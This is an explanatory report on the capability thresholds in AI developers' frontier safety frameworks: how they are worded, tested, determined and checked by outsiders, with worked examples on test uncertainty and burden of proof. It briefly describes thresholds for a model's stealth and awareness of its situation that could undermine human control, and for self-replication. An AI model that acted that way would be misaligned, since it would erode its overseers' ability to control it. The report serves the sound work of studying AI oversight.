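# Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety pledges: how they are set, tested, acted on and checked

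## What a capability threshold pledge is

A capability threshold pledge is a public promise by an advanced AI developer to take certain steps if one of its models proves able to do a particular dangerous thing. The stated level of dangerous ability is the capability threshold, and the steps are the pledged response. Developers collect these pledges in longer documents, generally called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's is titled the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

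The pledges cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that can draft contracts and repair software may also be able to explain virology or break into a bank's computers. These abilities emerge from general training, so a developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause serious harm when somebody tries to make it do so, not how it behaves with ordinary users. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's full ability with tools, careful prompting or further training, which is called elicitation. They often test a version without safeguards, because a determined user may find a way around them, and a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can remove them.

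*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives examples of tests in biology. It reports that Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, set the model tasks related to acquiring pathogens, and scored it on a public benchmark of biology questions. OpenAI concluded that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which is a judgement and not a test score.

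### Why the promises are conditional

A company could make a simpler promise, such as never to train a model above a certain size. Outsiders could check this limit fairly easily. But size is a rough guide to danger, and the company would have to choose the limit before anyone knew what models of that size could do. A low limit would rule out useful and harmless models, while a high limit might allow a dangerous one.

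A conditional pledge puts off the burden until the danger appears, which makes it much easier for a company with investors and rivals to sign. It also gives staff something to prepare for. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the policy has succeeded as a "forcing function", creating pressure to do safety work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

The drawback is that someone has to establish that the condition holds. Checking a limit on size only requires reading a number, but checking a phrase like "significantly helps a novice build a weapon" requires estimating how much a model would help unknown attackers, based on tests with stand-in people and tasks. Anthropic says in the same document that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough.

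### The five parts of a pledge

Suppose an imaginary developer publishes this:

> We will use a supervised trial with novices to measure whether a model can give a person with an undergraduate biology degree substantial help in making a weapon that could kill thousands. If our safety director finds that it can, we will not release the model until it has filters that hired attackers fail to break in thirty days. An outside laboratory will repeat the trial and publish its findings.

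The pledge has five parts: a capability, a test, a person who decides, a response and a check by outsiders. A reader can look for the same five in any real framework, although real frameworks spread them over dozens of pages and sometimes leave one vague.

The capability in this example has three parts: who gets help, how much help they get, and what it helps them do. Changing any of these might change which model triggers the pledge, for example if it specified experienced virologists instead of biology graduates. The example uses biological weapons because METR lists them among the three most common dangers in the frameworks, along with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

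The developer then tests the model. It recruits forty biology graduates, gives twenty of them the model and the other twenty a search engine, and asks each to write a laboratory plan for a harmless organism that resembles a dangerous one. Experts mark the plans. The trial measures a stand-in for the capability because letting volunteers make the real weapon would be too dangerous, and people continue to disagree about how closely the stand-in matches the real thing. A careful developer may add an early-warning test, which a model triggers before it reaches the threshold, leaving time to build the filters.

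Suppose the experts pass eleven plans from the group with the model and six from the group without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a lead that large in about one trial in ten. The pledge's wording allows the safety director to order a bigger trial and hold up the release, treat the threshold as crossed to be on the safe side, or decide that five extra plans are not "substantial" help. Her formal decision is called the determination, and the pledged response depends on it, whatever the trial showed.

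Under this pledge, the developer holds back release until the filters work, but can still use the unfiltered model internally or start training a stronger one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels partly for this reason. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

Suppose the director decides that the model falls short of the threshold, and the outside laboratory then repeats the trial with two hundred volunteers and finds a clear effect. The laboratory publishes its result, but the release goes ahead unless the director changes her mind, because the pledge depends on what she finds. To make the laboratory's check binding, the developer would need to add a sentence to the pledge, for instance that it will not release a model while the laboratory's finding stands.

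### From one proposal to twelve frameworks

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. People in the field also call the promises in these policies if-then commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the company's original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that to keep this promise the company defined levels of capability, attached required safeguards to each, and committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

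OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models. Four more companies joined later.

By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of these frameworks contain capability thresholds, but those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not, so a company can have a frontier safety framework without making the kind of pledge described above. The nine also differ in what they promise. METR found conditions for halting deployment in Amazon's and xAI's frameworks, but none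 for halting development.

The seven developers in the table all set thresholds.

| Developer | Framework | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, updated 15 April 2025; under revision in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.0, as listed by METR in December 2025 |
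| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Listed by METR in December 2025, without a version number |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Listed by METR in December 2025, without a version number |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Listed by METR in December 2025, without a version number |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Listed by METR in December 2025, without a version number |

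The last five rows may be out of date because these documents change quickly, so a company's current pledge is best checked on its website. When METR compiled its list, Anthropic was on version 2.2, and it issued five more versions between February and July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has lasted longer, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI still used the framework on 1 September to classify its new model, Astra.

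OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework can be confused with Microsoft's document of the same title. OpenAI (2026) published its document in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. California now legally requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### Outside findings inform the decision and rarely bind it

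Under real frameworks, outsiders are in much the same position as the imaginary laboratory that found a clear effect and could only publish it. They test models, read risk reports and criticise them, sometimes with a great deal of access, but the developer decides what to do.

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it. They receive outside feedback if any is available. The two executives approve the company's risk report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose, and then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. External reviewers get the report for formal review within a week of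 that step, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within thirty days, so their verdict will normally arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to move toward having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

Not every report gets a full review. Anthropic requires one when a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for an outside reader to judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality, but they cannot stop a release.

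The document's only real veto applies when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models make much of the danger unavoidable anyway. The board and the Trust must then both approve the risk report. Both are Anthropic's own governing bodies, and an outside test result does not trigger the veto. In its recommendations for the industry as a whole, Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, but it has not committed to that unilaterally.

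Similarly, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* its own conclusion that the model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says such determinations "may be reviewed" with the company's Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both bodies are part of OpenAI's own structure, and "may" allows a determination without that review.

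The evidence that outside results rarely bind developers is weaker for companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, but it describes them as intentions to set up internal and external oversight, which falls short of letting an outsider decide.

A case from November 2026 shows the difference in practice. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its August risk report, along with other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. Whether they had was a close call, and Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written with the help of a bot,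 that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking they had not.

METR's review may well have influenced Anthropic, but METR's doubt had no formal effect, because under Anthropic's policy the threshold counts as met when the company determines that it is. Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing, quoted by Zinner, to the US securities regulator. The company based the declaration on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

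Anthropic's chief executive has since called for legislation covering the whole industry, which would include mandatory testing and auditing (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, writes that the proposal would let regulators block a commercial release, or even training inside the company, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei also wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic already has some voluntarily.

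## Setting the threshold

Whoever drafts a pledge has to decide what to measure before deciding how much danger is too much. The imaginary developer with its forty biology graduates chose a capability, namely how much a model helps a novice. It could instead have chosen the computing power used to train the model, the harm people do with the model, or the estimated likelihood of that harm.

### What to measure

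A limit on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is as easy to check as any other limit on size. But better methods get more out of the same compute each year. In an example from Anthropic, a developer triples its compute in a year while better algorithms triple what each unit of compute achieves, for a ninefold gain overall. If the developer kept to a fixed compute limit instead, its training runs could still achieve three times as much by the end of the year. Anthropic's 2024 policy used compute only to schedule tests. It called for a full assessment whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements.

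OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the whole industry should compare models by another number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The higher the probability a model gives to the word or word fragment that actually comes next, the lower its perplexity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* puts the logarithm of OpenAI's score at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 more recently. Skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged over that period. If those are natural logarithms per fragment, the typical probability on the right fragment rose from about 37% to 45%, a change that would not by itself show that a model had learned to break into computers.

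Pachocki concedes this and other weaknesses, listed in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers test on different datasets, so their scores are hard to compare. Letting a model reason in writing before it answers makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, so small improvements near that floor may hide large jumps in ability. A commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts that perplexity is quite the right measure for pacing development but prefers it to compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* pairs perplexity with other evaluations, and according to PYMNTS, Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. Perplexity might work as an industry speed limit,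 but it would be a poor trigger for a particular safeguard because it doesn't show whether a developer should be building filters for biology or for hacking.

A drafter could define a threshold by the harm itself, as xAI does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes xAI's limit for misuse as more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. This avoids arguments about whether a good mark on a laboratory plan means anything, but the deaths have to happen before anyone can count them. Outcomes are more useful as a starting point from which the drafter works back to something testable, as Google DeepMind does. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, explains that the company traces the main foreseeable paths from a model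 to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

Estimated risk combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. Suppose a release would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from one in a thousand to three in a thousand. Expected deaths would rise from ten a year to thirty. If filters stopped nine in ten of the additional attacks, the increase would shrink from twenty expected deaths a year to two. The developer could compare that figure with a limit, much as engineers do in other dangerous industries. Risk is the only one of the four measures that takes safeguards into account. But someone has to estimate how many people want to carry out such an attack, how many of them would use this model and how many would succeed, with almost no past cases to go on. Stelling and colleagues found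 that none of the twelve companies they graded states its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity.

Capability became the usual choice largely because a developer can test it on one model, before release, without knowing how many attackers there are. It also helps a developer choose safeguards, so a model that helps novices with pathogens, for example, needs biology filters. OpenAI sets thresholds in an area only if it meets five conditions, one of which is measurability. The others are that there is a plausible path to the harm, that the harm is severe, that people could not already cause it with the tools of about 2021, and that it is immediate or irreversible.

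Developers don't set thresholds for dangers that nobody can yet measure well. OpenAI, for example, sets no High or Critical level for its "research categories", which include nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own.

A capability threshold can also become outdated without any change to the model, because attackers become more skilled or the cost of drawing out the model's abilities falls. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on whether they commit to watching for such changes, and ten scored 10% or less.

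### Where companies have drawn the line

The frameworks differ first in what they count as a disaster. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold is less than a tenth as high in lives and less than a hundredth as high in money. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as the destabilisation of global systems. For novel weapons, it specifies consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down because the version of its framework they read, from before April 2026, tied its thresholds to "severe harm" without defining the term.

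Biology shows the differences in wording most clearly, because the three largest developers all have thresholds for it.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the equipment itself | A highly dangerous new threat; or, with no human involved, the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or new one | No baseline in the wording |
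| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks causing significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon, and deploying it | No baseline in the wording |
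| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | Designing and deploying a new weapon from start to finish | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The baseline in the last column can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a rival has already released a model that gives novices most of the help they need. A slightly better model adds little compared with what is now available, but a great deal compared with the tools of 2021. If every developer used what is currently available as the baseline, each could release a model a little more dangerous than the last without ever crossing a threshold. Fixing the baseline at a particular date prevents this. Meta's framework is open to this objection because its test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, which, as Stelling and colleagues point out, defines risk relative to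 what already exists.

A single verb can also change where a threshold falls. OpenAI's High threshold covers help with creating a threat, while Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons requires help with both creating and deploying them. A model that helps a novice make a toxin but gives no useful help in spreading it could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is unusually specific about the people involved. Footnotes to the policy give the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes, and put the number of specialists the model would replace in the hundreds. An evaluator can use these details to decide whom to recruit for a trial and what expertise the model has to replace, although they don't specify a test score.

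Google DeepMind added tracked levels in April 2026 to catch significant risks that appear below its critical levels. One of them covers a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation. A model reaches it when the company "cannot rule out" that the model, without extra safeguards, would significantly undermine human control. This wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a model can reach the level when tests are inconclusive, whereas OpenAI's biology thresholds require a finding that the model has a particular capability.

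For cyberattacks, OpenAI's High level covers a model that removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The Critical level covers a model that, equipped with tools, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, or one that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad instruction. Read strictly, the first alternative would exclude a model that found dozens of grave flaws in one operating system. When OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, it described the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems and did not mention severity. Google DeepMind has a single, broader threshold, which a model reaches if it helps with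 high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks.

Meta ties its cyber threshold to outcomes. One of these, as Stelling and colleagues reproduce it, is the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice, with every system patched and staff logging in with a second form of identification. In Meta's scenario, the model chains together several techniques to demand a ransom or steal trade secrets, either quickly or for much less than criminals charge. Meta names reliably solving complex "capture the flag" challenges at a professional level as an ability that would make the attack possible. In these exercises, a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, so testers can score the result. Deciding whether a model that solves them could also compromise a real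 network still takes judgement, because a practice system has no security team watching it.

For AI research, the companies measure either what the model can do or how fast the field is moving.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What happens to the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Has the effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | No condition |
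| OpenAI, Critical | Acts as a superhuman research scientist | Or: a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | No separate condition | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Does all the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI, at about the same total cost | No condition |
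| Anthropic | Could replace all research scientists and engineers, at up to about five times the cost | Or: progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |

OpenAI calls its test of the model a leading indicator and its test of the pace of progress a lagging one. Testers might recognise a superhuman research agent before it has sped up progress, but a company can measure faster progress only after it has happened.

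Google DeepMind's phrase "any team" shows why drafters should watch for ambiguity. It could mean that automating one team is enough, or that the model must be able to replace every team. A model might meet the first condition years before the second.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold begins with a broad concern about AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now the company evaluates only AI research, because it considers that field easier to assess than the others and thinks that fast enough progress there could quickly lead to advances in the others. Under version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, a determination that either of two conditions holds is enough to meet the threshold.

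One condition is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five of what the staff costs. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, a model that could do all their work for $4 billion would count. The condition concerns what the models could do, so it can be met without the company dismissing anyone. A model that did 95% of the work and needed people for the rest would not meet it, however much faster the research went.

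The other condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two parts. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with two baselines that exclude significant help from AI: the rate the company would expect, and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

Suppose an index of AI ability rose by ten points a year over three generations, but would now rise by only five without AI's help because other sources of progress are shrinking. If AI keeps it rising by ten, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but the threshold is not met because the rate has not doubled from the earlier ten. Anthropic reasons that a trend like this might well continue steadily, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI.

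The second part requires it to be plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity, accounts for a substantial share of the doubling, and that the same trend would lead to still faster progress. "Plausible" is a fairly low bar for a claim about causes. The word "expect" also means that Anthropic can act on a forecast, as it did in November.

Doubling the rate of progress is also much harder than doubling each researcher's output. Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of ordinary progress in one. In its example, compute grows threefold and algorithms improve threefold in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years compound to an 81-fold gain, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one.

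Suppose that AI tools double every researcher's output while compute still grows threefold a year. At best, algorithms improve twice as fast and deliver two years' gains in one, which is ninefold. The total is then 27-fold, or a year and a half of ordinary progress. This is unlikely, because researchers with twice as many ideas still have to wait for the same computers to test them. If the pace of algorithmic improvement grew only with the square root of researchers' output, the total would be about 14-fold.

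| One year of research | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms | Total | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Output per researcher doubles, with bottlenecks | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Output per researcher doubles, without bottlenecks | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Doubled rate of progress | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

If compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as usual to reach the last row. Under the square-root assumption, that would take a ninefold increase in each researcher's output. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI had made its researchers four times as productive and still be below the threshold. The square root is only an example, and nobody knows the true relationship well.

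Even with these definitions, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it does not name an index of overall capabilities. It suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding responses.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher, at five times the 2024 pace of progress instead of twice a baseline. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that about three years' worth of progress could build up before this indicator is met. Seven months at five times the 2024 pace would produce that much. The objection is strong against the pace indicator, but OpenAI could in principle declare the threshold crossed earlier if it had evidence of a superhuman research agent.

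### How precise to be

A numerical threshold could prevent many of these disputes. If a pledge takes effect when a model scores 80% on a named biology exam, anyone with access to the model can check whether it has reached that score. But the exam may measure the wrong thing. One model might score 85% and be no help to a novice in a laboratory, while another scores 75% and supplies the one step the novice was missing. A threshold of "meaningful assistance" would cover only the second model, but it leaves the company to decide what is meaningful.

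Anthropic moved away from fixed tests in 2024. It argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and the danger, saying the science could not yet support an exact figure. These are reasonable points about the state of testing, but the changes leave outsiders with less to hold the company to. Anthropic acknowledges that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

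xAI's experience shows what outsiders gain from specific thresholds. The company included some in a draft of its framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final version without them. Stelling and colleagues could report the mismatch only because the draft had been specific.

Their study is the most detailed independent grading of the frameworks' wording. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored twelve companies in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them (which includes thresholds), treating them, and governance. On each criterion, a company could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" earned less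 than "we will". Two people scored the companies first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
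| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54% overall but only 39% on analysis and evaluation, the lowest such score among the four groups. Thresholds are therefore weak partly because no company has solved the problem, not only because some have neglected it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest for thresholds defined in words, at 50% each. Google DeepMind scored 25%, mostly because it then had only one level for each danger. Numerical thresholds were rare, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for them. No company convincingly explained why its thresholds, combined with their safeguards, would keep the remaining risk within the company's tolerance.

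The researchers acknowledge most of the grades' limits. They graded documents, so a company with careful staff but a vague framework scores badly. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, so a company could score well with a clear threshold set far too high. Their benchmark is deliberately ambitious. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy and Google DeepMind's is for a version without tracked levels, so neither score applies to the current wording. The findings about vague language are more reliable than the ranking because readers can check the quoted passages.

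A threshold can include a number and still be unmeasurable. Stelling and colleagues single out OpenAI's "1/5th" of the 2024 time as a rare quantitative threshold. The critique of OpenAI's red line calls the same threshold unmeasurable, because OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or specify how long "several months" is. The critique is right about this, since whether a company meets the threshold could depend on which two models it chooses to compare.

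Its proposed replacement is to halt when a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by METR's method and judged by an independent body. That would be clearer, but the test would be slow and expensive to build because testers would need a supply of two-month tasks and a reliable estimate of how long people take on each.

Google DeepMind defines its critical levels in words and sets separate alert thresholds, which a model is supposed to trigger before it reaches a critical level. These alert thresholds may draw on test results and expert opinion. When a model triggers one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level. If it is far away and the risk is acceptable, they may reset the alert threshold. The framework gives no figures for these thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell when a model should have triggered one.

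A drafter could go further and make a published number sufficient, but not necessary, to trigger the pledge. The imaginary developer might promise to treat its threshold as crossed whenever, in a trial of two hundred people, graduates with the model produce at least one and a half times as many passing plans as graduates with a search engine. It would also treat the threshold as crossed whenever the safety director concludes from other evidence that the model gives substantial help, even if the trial result is low. She could not then dismiss a high result. But the developer would sometimes have to build filters for a model that did not need them, because the test was easier than the real task.

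## Deciding whether a model has crossed it

Even a numerical threshold settles only the cases its drafters foresaw. In other cases, someone at the developer has to decide from test scores, trial results and expert opinions whether the model has crossed it. That decision depends on the model's abilities, but also on which tests the developer ran, how hard the testers tried, and who bears the burden of proof.

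### From test results to a determination

A supervised trial with novices takes weeks, so developers usually start with tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets "indicator" scores for these automated tests, and a model that reaches one may have reached the capability threshold. Staff can then follow up with slower, more realistic assessments, such as a trial with people or a review by specialists.

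The scores depend heavily on elicitation. Testers choose which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has, how much computing power it can use on each task, and whether to train it further. Refusals count as failures in a raw score, so careful testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses.

The developer then compares the scores with an early-warning line set below the threshold, such as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and that the company was speeding up its work on safeguards. The gap between the two levels, called the safety margin, has to be wide enough to allow for test errors and for any gains in capability before the safeguards are ready.

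Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's senior staff. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. It may also ask outside experts for an opinion, which it weighs along with the other evidence. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI loosened its wording in November 2026, so it is unclear whether every determination still goes through the group.

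Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, decide together whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework named no single official to make this decision. It left internal councils, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, to approve the response once a model reached an alert threshold.

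None of the three frameworks lets an outside result decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Many outside results are reviews of the developer's own evidence, not new tests. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), for example, is based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers who see only the developer's evidence can catch a bad argument, but they would probably miss any ability that the developer's tests missed.

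### Nine passes out of fifty

The imaginary developer from earlier adds an automated test of fifty tasks, drawn from a large pool of laboratory-planning problems, and sets its alert line at a 20% pass rate. The model passes nine tasks, or 18%, so it appears to be just below the line.

But the fifty tasks are only a sample. With a different fifty, the same model might have passed six or thirteen. A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. It contains every true pass rate p that satisfies

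|0.18 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 50)

The square root is the typical sampling error for a model whose true rate is p. The interval therefore includes every value of p for which a score of 18% is within about two typical errors of p. It runs from about 10% to 31%, so the developer can neither show nor rule out that the model has crossed the alert line.

The next step depends on where the pledge puts the burden of proof. The table compares three rules that use the same 20% alert line.

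| Tasks passed | Observed rate | 95% interval | Crossed if the observed rate reaches the line | Crossed unless the developer can rule it out | Crossed only if the evidence establishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 3–19% | No | No | No |
| 9 | 18% | 10–31% | No | Yes | No |
| 12 | 24% | 14–37% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 16 | 32% | 21–46% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the pledge requires the developer to rule out a crossing, the model is cleared only with four passes or fewer, whereas establishing a crossing takes at least sixteen. A result from five to fifteen neither rules out a crossing nor establishes one, so the decision depends on which of the two the pledge requires.

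More tasks would narrow the interval, but slowly. At an observed rate of 18%, the developer would need about 1,540 tasks to bring the top of the interval below 20%. Few developers have that many good tasks in biology, where a specialist may have to write and check each one. The interval also assumes that the tasks are independent. If twenty of the fifty depend on the same piece of knowledge, the real uncertainty is larger.

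The safety margin can run out for the same reason. Suppose the developer thinks models become dangerous at a pass rate of about 40%, expects the rate to rise by five points a month, and needs three months to build its filters. If the true rate is now 18%, the developer has a little over four months, but if it is 31%, the developer has less than two and the filters will be late. The alert line at 20% allows one spare month, or five points, while the interval extends thirteen points above the observed score.

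A developer could also choose the burden of proof by comparing how bad the two mistakes would be. If the safety director initially treated every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, nine passes out of fifty would leave about a 42% chance that the model's true rate is 20% or higher. If wrongly clearing the model is twenty times as bad as building unnecessary filters, she should build them whenever that chance exceeds one in twenty-one, or about 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should wait until it exceeds 50%. The same nine passes therefore justify building the filters in the first case but not in the second, so a company that doesn't disclose how it weighs the two mistakes hasn't really explained its decision.

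### Acting without proof

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards. It called the rating precautionary, saying it did not have definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the capability the threshold describes.

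Anthropic had done much the same two months earlier. It released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without having concluded that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule out the relevant danger as it had for earlier models.

Precaution is a sensible response to an inconclusive test, and it is often faster than running a better one. But biology filters also hinder legitimate biologists, and the rating becomes less informative because "High" now covers both models that have the capability and models that might. A reader cannot tell from the label what a novice could do with ChatGPT agent.

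In both cases the company could still release its product, which probably made caution easier. A developer whose pledge required it to stop training would have a much stronger reason to insist on proof. A good record of precautionary ratings in biology therefore doesn't show that the same company would be as cautious about a threshold that would restrict it more.

### How tests mislead

The arithmetic above assumes that the score reflects what the model can do. Suppose the imaginary developer's staff give the same model that passed nine tasks a better search tool and let it check its own work, and it now passes fourteen. The interval becomes 17% to 42%, which includes the 40% at which the developer thinks models become dangerous. The earlier interval did not account for weak elicitation, because a confidence interval covers only sampling error.

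One remedy is to train a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models, since anyone who downloaded them could do the same. Staff trained a version to excel at biology and hacking. That version still did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. This is much better evidence than an ordinary test score, although a future attacker with better training methods could make the model more dangerous than OpenAI did.

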